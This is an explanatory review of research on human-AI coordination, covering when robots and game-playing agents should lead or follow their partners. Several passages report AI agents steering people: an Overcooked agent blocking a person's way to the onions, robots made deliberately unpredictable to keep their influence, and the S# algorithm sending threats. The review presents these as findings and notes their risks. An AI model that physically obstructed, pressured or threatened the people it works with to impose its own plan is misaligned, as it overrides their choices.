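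In a second experiment, from Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, 51 people each used a joystick to guide a real robot arm toward one of two bottles. They first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal.

The person can only request a direction with the joystick, and the robot decides where the arm goes. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal would therefore ignore the person. To prevent this, the researchers gave the robot 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and subtracted 0.32 for every step in which the robot was clearly heading for one bottle and the person for the other. About three such steps cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage.

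In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), the robot can begin its test without disagreeing with the person, by moving straight ahead, which commits it to neither bottle. It then watches whether the person keeps pushing the joystick to one side.

| Robot | Table: people who switched to the better goal | Bottles: people who switched to the better goal in at least one of three trials |
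|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the person** | All, since they could not finish otherwise | Not applicable; the arm always went there |
| **Only follows the person** | 26% | 2 of 17 |
| **Estimates adaptability** | 57% | 12 of 16 (9 of 16 in the last trial) |

In both experiments, people trusted the robot that estimated their adaptability significantly more than the robot that ignored them (p = .048 for the table and p = .010 for the bottles). Some people called the robot that ignored them stubborn or badly programmed.

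People also trusted the robot that estimated adaptability about as much as the robots that only followed. In the table study, its trust ratings were at most half a point lower on a five-point scale. In the bottle study, the difference was not significant, but with 16 and 17 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

The evidence is weaker for the gain in performance than for the change in behavior. In the bottle task, team performance was significantly better than with the robot that only followed (p = .001), but performance meant reaching the bottle that the researchers had labeled as better. The results show that a robot can get many people to change their approach without losing their trust, but not how much a real team would gain from the change.

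### Asking instead of pushing

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues also had the robot HERB choose between turning the table and speaking. One version could give the command "Let's rotate the table clockwise." The robot kept a separate estimate of the person's compliance, the probability that they follow a spoken command, because people may respond differently to words and to actions. Another version could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," which the researchers expected to make people more adaptable.

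They compared these with the silent robot in an online study with 151 people.

| What the robot could do | People who switched to the better goal |
|---|---|
| **Only turn the table** | 60% |
| **Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task"** | 79% |
| **Also give a command** | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than either alternative, while the difference between 60 and 79 percent was not significant. Trust in the commanding robot and the silent one was equivalent to within half a point. The researchers could not show this for the robot that claimed to know best, and they concluded that it had failed to keep people's trust. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower.

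People's comments suggest they disliked the claim. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me." A more assertive version, without the words "I think," got 90 percent to switch in a follow-up with 52 people. This was not significantly better than 79 percent, and people still doubted the robot.

Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that people couldn't check whether HERB knew best. They contrast this with a driving study in which a car announced an obstacle that the driver could see. HERB never gave its actual reason, that it couldn't see the door from the other side. The experiment therefore compared a request with an unsupported claim, and a real explanation might have worked better.

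A command also tells the person exactly which action will match the robot's, so even someone who doesn't care which way the table turns has a reason to follow it. A robot can convey some of the same information through the controls. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), a robot conveyed its intent through a guidance field while a person helped control it, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred this to the two alternatives. Talking helps even when the partners' interests partly conflict. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that communication was the main influence on whether people cooperated with an AI in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other, and that a single exchange was enough.

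### People who change their minds about the robot

In the original model, a person's adaptability is fixed throughout a task, but people's willingness to adapt can depend on what they have learned about the robot. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa had 43 people do the table task in two parts, and reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability in between. They expected people who had refused to adapt in the first part to trust the robot more after it adapted to them, and so to be more willing to follow it in the second.

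Trust in the robot rose, but only 13 percent of the people who had kept their own way in the first part switched in the second. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, since their way of doing the task had worked. Everyone who had switched in the first part stayed with the robot's way. In the first part, 47 percent ended with the robot's goal, compared with 53 percent in the second, which is not a significant difference.

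In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who did not adapt to the robot in the table task, 79 percent did not adapt in the hallway either, but only half of those who had adapted did so again. Behavior in the first task explained 12 percent of the variation in the second, so adaptability was at best a weak personal trait.

Many of the people who held out expected the robot to give way. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one said. They had worked out the robot's strategy and were leading it. The model can't represent this because it assumes that people react only to the robot's recent moves. A robot using the model will estimate a low *a* for a person who has correctly predicted that it will give way.

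The same thing can happen to other methods of influencing people. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun et al., 2022) found that a common game-theoretic method became less effective over repeated interactions as people learned to anticipate the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports the same pattern in online and in-person studies, and attributes it to models of humans that assume people always respond to the same behavior in the same way. The 2022 paper also found that robots kept their influence longer if they deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate, which is an awkward remedy for a partner that people are supposed to coordinate with.

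Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, let the person's willingness change during the task. Their robot estimates the person's stubbornness at step *k* as

*φ*(*k*) = *φ*(0) · exp(*g*(*k*)/*η*),

where *g* is accumulated discomfort and *η* is the person's tolerance. At each step, *g* grows by the probability that the person would rather be heading somewhere else. The robot leads until *φ* exceeds 1, and then follows for the rest of the task. Suppose *φ*(0) is 0.5, *η* is 10, and there is a 70 percent chance that the person prefers another route. The robot gives way after ten steps. With a tolerance of 15, it gives way after 15.

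Mahmud and colleagues estimated tolerance by showing 20 people videos of a robot leading the way and asking when they would stop following. They then simulated human-robot teams. In one environment, the average penalty for distance and collision risk was 2,280 when the robot always followed and 1,767 when it led a person of medium tolerance. By the time this simulated person took over, the pair had moved so far that the robot's route was now the person's first choice too.

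This only partly answers the objection. In the model, a person's stubbornness can only grow, so the model can't describe someone who becomes more willing to do things the robot's way. It also leaves out what people learn from one task to the next. Nobody in the study carried anything with a robot. The cost function also left out the person's discomfort, and that omission favors a robot that leads for longer.

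### Whether the robot's way is better

In all these experiments, the researchers decided that the robot's choice was the right one. In the hallway experiment, they assigned the robot whichever side the person had chosen. Some people refused to adapt because they believed that one should walk on the right, which is a good convention.

A robot has less reason to lead if it may be wrong about the payoffs. Suppose it believes that matching on A is worth 10 points a round, but it may be worth only 2. With a person whose adaptability is 0.5, the pair should match in about eight of ten rounds. Leading then has a higher expected score than the 60 points from following only if the robot is more than 69 percent sure that matching on A is worth 10 points.

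Nikolaidis and colleagues reply that robots sometimes have information that people lack, as HERB does about its own sensor. They also describe a version of the model in which people learn from results, so the robot can let a bad plan fail, or fail on purpose, to show the person why another plan is better. This at least gives the person evidence to judge for themselves, but it is acceptable only when failure does little harm.

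A robot may be right about the task but wrong about what the person wants. One participant complained that the fixed robot wouldn't turn the table "in the direction that would make me do the least amount of work." The robot's reward didn't include the person's effort, so it treated the interaction as a common-payoff game when it was a general-sum game for the person. This raises separate questions about who should lead.

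The main safeguard is that the robot gives way to people who insist, but this is imperfect. In simulations of the bottle task, even people with an adaptability of 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle, because the arm was already close to it by the time the robot recognized that they wouldn't switch.

The safeguard also does little for people who yield easily. Adaptability measures how readily someone switches, but a person may switch readily and still mind a great deal. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an agent normally adapts by itself and speaks only when the human needs to change. Thirty-two volunteers rated its instructions reasonable in nearly 75 percent of scenarios, but they disagreed about which partner should adapt. To respect such differences, a robot would also have to estimate how much each person loses by switching.

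## Training agents against partners that adapt

The robots that estimated people's adaptability relied on a hand-written model with one unknown number per person. People in a kitchen can react in too many ways for a model that simple. Two projects from 2026 instead trained agents with practice partners that adapt to the agents' play, so that the agents could learn when to lead.

### Why fixed partners produce followers

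Suppose an agent trains on ten-round A/B games in which half its partners always play A and half always play B. It soon learns to try A once and then match whatever the partner plays. With a partner who always plays B, each further round of A would lose the agent 6 points without changing the partner's play, so training removes any tendency to persist in playing A.

Now the agent meets a person who starts with B but would switch after seeing A twice. The agent tries A once, then switches to B, and the pair earns 54. They would have earned 80 if the agent had played A throughout.

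*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) identifies this as a general flaw in training with fixed partners. Each practice partner is in effect a leader committed to one convention, so the agent learns to follow any convention, however poor.

Two followers can also end up with nothing. Suppose a pair can make any of three recipes, and a wrong ingredient ruins the dish. An agent that guesses the recipe is right a third of the time. An agent that waits to see what its partner picks up is nearly always right and loses only a few seconds. Waiting is the better habit as long as the partner always starts, but two agents that have both learned it may stand there until time runs out. (In the A/B game, two players who copied each other had the opposite problem, because both kept moving.)

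Language models can also deadlock. In *DPBench* (2026), five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had to share resources that they all needed, and under a minimal prompt they deadlocked in every run. Prompting them to reason about what the others would do cut this to 5 percent of runs, and prompting them to randomize the timing of their commitments cut it to zero. Reasoning about the others helps less when the agents are all alike and face equally good options, because, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out, an agent that can't decide between two targets will predict the same indecision in its copy.

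People may often be followers too, and an AI that only follows is a poor match for them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observed that people in Overcooked mostly do the next available job and rarely try to change what their partner is doing.

### Probing, steering and giving way

Sriraman and colleagues train their agent in four steps.

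1. They train 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents settle on different conventions.
2. They pair every agent with every other, record the scores in a table, and use it to sort the agents into conventions.
3. They train adaptive partners, each with agents from only some of the conventions. Such a partner can follow two or more conventions, but never all of them.
4. They train the final agent with both the fixed agents and the adaptive partners.

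The table in the second step is called a cross-play matrix. For four agents in the A/B game, it might look like this:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent 4** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Agents 1 and 2 have identical rows, so they follow the same convention. The same is true of agents 3 and 4. One of the two sorting methods groups agents with similar rows. The other approximates the table as *ZWZ*<sup>T</sup>, where the matrix *Z* records how strongly each agent belongs to each convention and the matrix *W* records the reward for each convention. Both methods require the number of conventions as an input, which Sriraman and colleagues chose from their knowledge of each game.

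The sorting also corrects a bias in the population. Self-play finds some conventions much more easily than others, so a few can dominate training. In a separate test, giving every convention equal weight raised an agent's score with new partners by up to 40 percent.

The final agent learns to test conventions because each adaptive partner it trains with can follow only some of them. It tries a good convention, sees whether the partner follows, and tries another if not. If none works, it follows the partner's convention. If every adaptive partner could follow every convention, the agent would only need to find out whether its partner was adaptive and then insist on the best convention.

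Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three environments. In a repeated matrix game, two players try to pick the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In a rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object using one of five methods, handing it back and forth and switching tools, which takes time.

The results below are for the versions in which every convention has a different value. Each result is the pair's score as a percentage of the best possible score with that partner. "Best rival" means whichever of seven other agents did best in that column.

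| Environment | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix game** | 95% | 86% | 64% | 81% |
| **Rendezvous** | 88% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| **Task-Relay** | 61% | 63% | 18% | 67% |

Sriraman and colleagues report overall gains of 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and losses of 0 to 5 percent with fixed ones. The loss in the matrix game looks larger here because their summary uses raw scores, to which partners with a low-scoring convention contribute little. Much of the loss occurs with those partners. When a partner was fixed on the worst convention, the agent kept probing for three to six rounds, while most rival agents matched the partner within one to three.

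The rivals did so badly in Task-Relay because both agents kept making noncommittal moves, each waiting for the other to choose a method. Even in a version where all methods earned the same reward, one rival whose training had included adaptive partners scored 88 out of 100 with fixed partners and 9 with adaptive ones. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trained only with fixed partners, fell only from 90 to 83 in that version. Training with adaptive partners is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid deadlock.

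All the partners were artificial, but Hong and colleagues had already shown in a study with ten users that an agent can steer real people. Their agent learned from recordings of people playing Overcooked together. In one kitchen, where soup earned double if the person delivered it, the agent put a plate near the person, who dropped an onion and served the soup. In another, where tomato soup was worth more, the agent blocked the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, the agent did no better than the other agents, so its advantage came from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective would steer people toward worse results.

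### Three levels of training

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) also trained an agent with adaptive partners, and then tested it with people. In its version of Overcooked, a pair has 40 timesteps to make one of three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, so neither player can make one alone. The same pair plays five episodes in a row, and the agent can remember the earlier ones.

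Training has three levels:

- **Level 0** consists of three hand-written cooks, each of which makes only one salad.
- **Level 1** consists of adaptive partners trained with those cooks. Since they don't know which cook they have, they learn to watch and follow.
- **Level 2** is the final agent, which trains with ten level-1 partners whose behavior is frozen.

The level-1 partners are frozen, meaning they no longer learn, but they still respond to what the agent does during a game.

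Biswas and colleagues first trained six kinds of agent, including their own design, with the fixed cooks alone. The baseline agents succeeded in about 95 percent of episodes with fixed cooks, but with unfamiliar adaptive partners the six agents succeeded in only 35 to 63 percent. When the same six designs were trained with adaptive partners instead, success rose to between 68 and 92 percent. The worst design improved from 35 percent to 92, the best result, while Biswas and colleagues' own design rose from 63 to 82 percent. The choice of practice partners therefore mattered more than the design of the network. However, the test partners came from the same training procedure as the adaptive practice partners, which favored the agents trained with them.

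The agents also differed in who chose the recipe. Biswas and colleagues counted a player as committed once it picked up an ingredient of the salad the pair later plated. When paired with fixed cooks, level-1 partners committed second in 85.5 percent of episodes. The level-2 agent committed first in 79.6 percent of episodes with unfamiliar level-1 partners, compared with 23 to 46 percent for the baselines trained only with fixed cooks.

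Success did not depend significantly on who committed first (89 percent when the agent led and 83 percent when it followed). This comparison excludes episodes in which nothing reached the plate, so it can't measure how often leading prevented a deadlock.

In a harder kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two. The level-2 agent succeeded in 77 percent of episodes, compared with 28 to 41 percent for the baselines, which had trained only with fixed cooks. The agent would pick up an ingredient and hold it while its partner reacted. Partners who could use the ingredient responded after a median of 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for the others.

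This probing rarely led to success in an episode that had started badly. When the first ingredient was wrong for the partner, the agent switched in 61 percent of cases, and only 21 percent of those episodes succeeded. But the first ingredient was right for the partner 87 percent of the time. An agent that guessed in the first episode and remembered the answer for the other four would do about as well, so probing may mainly help in later episodes.

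Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1 without training it for the game. With partners who could make every salad, it succeeded in 89 percent of episodes, slightly more than the level-2 agent. With the limited partners, it succeeded in only 33 percent, although its success rate rose from 16 percent in the first episode to 46 percent in the fifth. A capable model may therefore not need special training to lead a willing partner, but GPT-6.1 had much more trouble finding out what a partner could do.

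In the user study, 25 people each played ten episodes with the level-2 agent and ten with PACE, the baseline that Biswas and colleagues considered strongest. Pairs delivered the salad in 79.6 percent of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0 percent with PACE (p = .024). The success rate rose over the five episodes with the level-2 agent but stayed flat with PACE. People rated the level-2 agent as significantly more adaptive and felt less rushed with it.

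Only 25 people took part, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain, and the reported test implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 51 percentage points. PACE had trained only with fixed cooks. The study did not include the version trained with adaptive partners, which had done about as well as the level-2 agent in simulation. Participants had also practiced with rule-based partners that might favor particular recipes. This may have taught them to let their partner choose, which would help an agent that leads.

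### Private signals

A simpler way to give an agent an adaptive partner is to train two agents together and let both keep learning. But they can develop private signals that no other partner would understand. For example, stepping left twice might come to mean "tomato".

Biswas and colleagues trained nine pairs this way. The agents succeeded in every episode with their own partners, but in only 18.75 percent of episodes when the researchers mixed the pairs. Agents from nested training lost 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners. Jointly trained agents from different pairs often failed even when both had settled on the same salad, so choosing different recipes can't explain every failure. Private signals would explain these failures, but so would unfamiliar situations, which Gessler and colleagues found cause most such failures in ordinary Overcooked.

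Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training produces no private signaling conventions, which they define as arbitrary protocols that are incompatible with every other solution to the task. They make three assumptions:

- The hand-written cooks use no private signals.
- At each level, the agent learns the policy with the highest average score against at least two partners, and some single policy is a best response to all of them.
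- The partners stay frozen while the agent trains.

Let *V<sub>j</sub>*(*π*) be the score of policy *π* with partner *j*, and *V<sub>j</sub>*\* the best possible score with that partner. For *k* partners,

(1/*k*) Σ *V<sub>j</sub>*(*π*) ≤ (1/*k*) Σ *V<sub>j</sub>*\*,

and the two sides are equal only if *π* does as well as possible with every partner. By the second assumption, some policy achieves this, so the policy with the highest average must achieve it too. The agent therefore works with partners that use no private signals. An agent that relied on private signals couldn't do that, so the trained agent doesn't rely on them. The same argument then applies at the next level.

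The researchers can guarantee the first and third assumptions through the training setup. The second is much stronger, because an agent usually needs time to identify its partner. In a ten-round A/B game, the best possible score is 100 with a partner who always plays A and 60 with one who always plays B, for an average of 80. No agent can achieve both, because it must choose its first move before seeing its partner play. If it starts with A, it gets 100 and 54, for an average of 77. Sriraman and colleagues mention the same loss from adapting during play.

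The conclusion probably holds in a weaker form. An agent that averages 77 out of a possible 80 works with ordinary partners, so it isn't relying on a code that only one partner understands. But it may still have habits that suit its practice partners better than other people, and the theorem doesn't rule those out.

### What the AI still has to assume about people

The people in the user study did not need to model the AI, so this is still one-sided adaptation. But the AI's task is now harder, because deciding when to lead requires a second-order model of how its partner will respond to it. Here that model is implicit in a network trained with responsive partners.

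Training with these practice partners also assumes that people expect the AI to behave in a fixed way. Level-1 partners learned to cook with fixed cooks, so they treat the agent as another one whose recipe they have to discover. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learner can succeed with every forgiving partner, so some assumption about how people adapt is unavoidable. Assuming that people expect a fixed partner seems reasonable for those who wait and follow, but less so for others.

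Someone who has noticed that the agent gives way after a few attempts can hold out, as some people did with the table-carrying robot. Another person may try to lead at the same time as the agent, which can make coordination worse but doesn't always. The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* tests the agent with a copy of itself. In the matrix game with unequal payoffs, the two copies achieved 60 percent of the possible score, while rival agents paired with their own copies achieved 71 to 92 percent. But in the rendezvous game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay's copies achieved 65 percent and the rivals' 49 to 64 percent.

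Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt by reasoning in levels, and that their method doesn't yet model partners who reason at level 3 or above. People may instead use the situation to decide who leads. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car. In the best crossings, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. The player with the better starting position and speed tended to go first, and the car's player had a further advantage because their penalty for a collision was smaller.

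Yang and colleagues then tested language models on recorded encounters. Prompting the models to infer the other player's intention before acting did not significantly reduce their risk of collision. Prompts that described how people settle who goes first improved coordination in all five models. In live games, an agent based on these principles scored 43 percent more than pairs of people. That result comes from one simple game, but it suggests that an AI can sometimes learn from the situation when to lead, without working out how deeply its partner reasons.

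## Leading and following a learner in repeated games

In Overcooked, a leader who picks a good recipe helps both players, but in a general-sum game the leader can also claim the larger share. Suppose a couple want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they face the same choice every week, the football fan can lead without announcing anything, by going to the football until the other turns up.

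### Stubbornness and threats

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) studied this kind of leading with programs that use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff from each action. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it just took, moving it a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received plus 0.9 times its highest estimate for the next action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but 10 percent of the time it picks at random, in case another action has become better.

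A Q-learner with a fixed partner ends up playing a best response. Littman and Stone call it a follower because it adapts as if its own behavior had no effect on its partner. When two followers play each other, each adapts to a partner that is also adapting, and what they settle on depends largely on chance.

Two of the games they used show when this matters. Assurance has the form of Lewis's stag hunt, in which a hunter needs help to catch a stag but can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to give way. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

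| Assurance | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **You hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Partner gives way | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You give way** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **You go straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Littman and Stone wrote two leader strategies. One of them, Bully, works out how a best-responding partner would reply to each of its actions, then always plays the action that earns it the most, as a Stackelberg leader would. In Assurance, the partner matches Bully's action. Bully earns 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare, so it hunts stag. In Chicken, Bully earns 1.5 if it gives way, because the partner then goes straight, and 3.5 if it goes straight, because the partner then gives way. It therefore always goes straight.

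Godfather uses a threat instead. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In Assurance both play stag, and in Chicken both give way. Godfather plays its half of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the partner played theirs. Otherwise it plays whatever holds the partner to the payoff they could have guaranteed alone, which is 1 in Assurance and 1.5 in Chicken.

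Littman and Stone had each pair play 30,000 rounds. The figures are the average payoff per round, over the last 5,000 rounds, for the agent named on the left. Some learners had no memory, while others remembered their own previous action.

| Agent playing with the learner | Assurance, no memory | Assurance, memory | Chicken, no memory | Chicken, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A learner of the same kind** | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
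| **Bully** | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| **Godfather** | 1.39 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Two learners without memory averaged 1.43 in Assurance, less than half of what they could have earned. They usually chose the same action, but it was often hare. The average and the variation between runs are consistent with about a quarter of the pairs settling on stag.

Bully earns 2.85 in Assurance rather than 3 because the learner sometimes moves at random. The learner hunts stag 95 percent of the time, so Bully earns 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. The learner earns slightly more, 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95, so both players benefit from Bully always hunting stag.

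In Chicken, it helps only Bully, which earns 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375 while the learner earns 1.475. Together they earn 4.85, about the same as two learners without memory (4.90), so Bully secures the larger share without raising the total. Godfather and a learner with memory earn about 2.95 each.

Godfather's threat works reliably only if the partner can connect the punishment with what it did. In Assurance, the learner without memory can't do this, so Godfather earns only 1.39 with it. In Chicken, pairs sometimes cooperated without a threat that both could understand. Two learners with memory mostly gave way to each other. Every few dozen rounds, one tried going straight, did well for a while, and went back to giving way once its partner had adjusted.

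Both strategies are designed for a partner who follows. Two Bullies in Chicken crash every round and earn 1 each, whereas two Godfathers would cooperate. Littman and Stone also point out that a player in Chicken has an incentive to act stupid, because a partner convinced that the player will go straight no matter what will eventually give way.

An agent that doesn't know whether its partner will follow can try leading and give up if that fails. *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following* (Knobbout and Vreeswijk, 2011) builds a general strategy on this plan. It also describes a game in which nobody can lead. One player earns 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, but the partner earns 0 whatever happens. No reward or threat can influence this partner, so the player can do no better than look for a pattern in the partner's actions and follow it. The paper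 adds that even a Q-learner leads to some extent if it learns slowly.

Bully always repeats one action, but a leader can sometimes do better by committing to a random mix of actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which *p* is the probability of one of the leader's actions. The leader earns 3 + *p* when *p* is below 1/2, but above 1/2 the follower switches actions and the leader earns 1 + *p*. The leader does best at exactly 1/2, where it earns 3.5 if the indifferent follower makes the choice the leader prefers. Repeating a single action earns it at most 3. But the leader can lead only if the follower can observe its policy. A person can spot a repeated action within a few rounds, but would need many rounds to tell a mix of 50 percent from one of 40 percent.

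### Walking a teammate to a better outcome

Leading can also take several steps. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies an agent whose partner best-responds to its recent moves. Both receive the same payoff, and the agent knows that the partner follows this rule. The partner may not know the payoffs well enough to find the best outcome, or may not trust the agent to do its part.

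| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays X** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent plays Y** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Agent plays Z** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been playing X and earning 25 a round, although they could earn 40 by both playing Z. The partner's best response is always to match the agent's action, so a partner who remembers only one round plays whatever the agent played last. The agent can switch straight to Z or play Y first.

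| Plan | Agent's moves | Partner's moves | Payoffs | Loss compared with 40 a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | X, X, X, X | X, X, X, X | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 15 in every round |
| **Jump** | X, Z, Z, Z | X, X, Z, Z | 25, 0, 40, 40 | 15 + 40 = 55 |
| **Go by way of Y** | X, Y, Z, Z | X, X, Y, Z | 25, 10, 33, 40 | 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 |

Going through Y takes one round longer but loses 3 fewer points, because the pair never earns 0. Three rounds after leaving X, the agent is ahead, with 83 points instead of the 75 it would have earned by staying.

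A partner with a longer memory is harder to lead. If the partner best-responds to the agent's last three moves, the agent has to play Z twice before the partner switches to it, so jumping loses 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. Jumping is now slightly better than going by way of Y, which takes two rounds of Y and three of Z before the partner reaches Z, for a total loss of 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. (Stone and colleagues give 106, apparently because they counted the first round's payoff of 25 instead of its loss of 15.)

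Detours like this are common in larger games. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size and assumed a partner with a one-round memory. Of the 3 × 3 games, 44 had at least one starting point from which the agent should not jump directly to the best action. Of the 10 × 10 games, 928 did.

Finding the path that loses the least payoff is quick if the partner remembers one round, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory. On a laptop, the program took under 30 seconds for a game with 60 actions per player and a one-round memory. With a five-round memory, it could handle only four actions per player in that time.

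The agent shouldn't always aim for the best outcome, either. If its partner sometimes acts at random, it should prefer an action that has a reasonably good payoff whatever the partner does. In another of the games, the highest payoff is 100, but with a partner who acts at random 40 percent of the time, the agent does better to aim for a payoff of 99, where a random action by the partner does less harm. With several teammates, the best outcome may be unreachable. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that the agent should then lead the team into the best cycle of joint actions it can reach.

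This is all one-sided adaptation, because the partner doesn't need to know that anyone is leading them. But planning such a path requires knowing how the partner responds, which the table-carrying robot had to estimate as it went.

### A learning algorithm that talks to people

Littman and Stone's learners played for thousands of rounds, far longer than a person would. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could learn to cooperate with people within a few rounds. They first compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player, two-action game. Only S++, which Crandall had developed earlier, was among the best on all six of their measures at every game length. Bully ranked third overall, but in the longest games it ranked 20th when the algorithms were compared by their worst results.

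S++ can both lead and follow. It begins by working out a set of strategies from the payoffs. Some propose a way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it, much as Godfather does. Others make a proposal without the threat, and one simply learns a best response. S++ also keeps an aspiration level *α*, the average payoff it believes it can achieve, and uses only strategies that could reach it. After every *m* rounds, it updates this level to

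*λ*<sup>*m*</sup>*α* + (1 − *λ*<sup>*m*</sup>)*R*,

where *R* is its average payoff in those rounds and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *λ*<sup>*m*</sup> is 0.8, an aspiration of 3 falls to 2.8 after a run of rounds that average 2. In Chicken, S++ therefore starts by trying to bully a copy of itself and settles for a fair outcome when this fails. With Bully as its partner, it learns to give way.

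S++ did less well with people. In a first study with four games of at least 50 rounds, people paired with S++ reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues define the cooperative outcome as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone.

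They then added messaging to the algorithm and named the new version S#. Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, threats and praise. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they aren't binding and sending them doesn't directly change either player's payoff. S# announces what its current strategy calls for. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favors strategies that fit the proposal, but it gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't keep to them.

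In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often without talk, but talk doubled the rate of cooperation in both kinds of pair. People rated S# about as intelligent and as clear in its intentions as human partners, although it sent significantly more threats and expressions of hate.

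Two copies of S# did better still. Without talking, they cooperated about as often as people who could talk, and when they could talk, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and many broke promises. The researchers estimate that without these habits, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes nothing else about their play would have changed.

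S# did as well as human partners without a detailed model of the person. The 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines* presents this as evidence that cooperation doesn't require such a model. But S#'s success with people depended on messages they could understand. These messages give the person an expectation about the AI, so the arrangement assumes more about the human than pure one-sided adaptation does. Without messages, the algorithm still adapted to people but did no better with them than people did with each other.

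### Language models and taking turns

The couple's choice between football and ballet is a standard game, the Battle of the Sexes. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used a version in which the football fan earns 10 and the ballet fan 7 if both go to the football. The payoffs are reversed if both go to the ballet, and both get 0 if they go separately. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns getting their preferred event.

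GPT-4, as the football fan, played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two options. It chose football every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. An agent that looks only at how often its partner chooses each option would do the same, because when each is equally likely, choosing football earns 5 on average and choosing ballet earns 3.5. An agent that copies its partner's last move would do even worse, failing to match in every round after the first, because an alternating partner never repeats a move. To coordinate with a partner who takes turns, an AI has to recognize the pattern and act on it.

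GPT-4 could recognize its partner's alternation but didn't use this knowledge in choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's moves, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when they presented the same game as one between two other players.

They therefore had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before each choice, a technique they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then alternated from round 5, and its match rate with the alternating program rose from 50 to 80 percent. It also became better at following a program that always chose ballet, with which its match rate rose from 60 to 90 percent.

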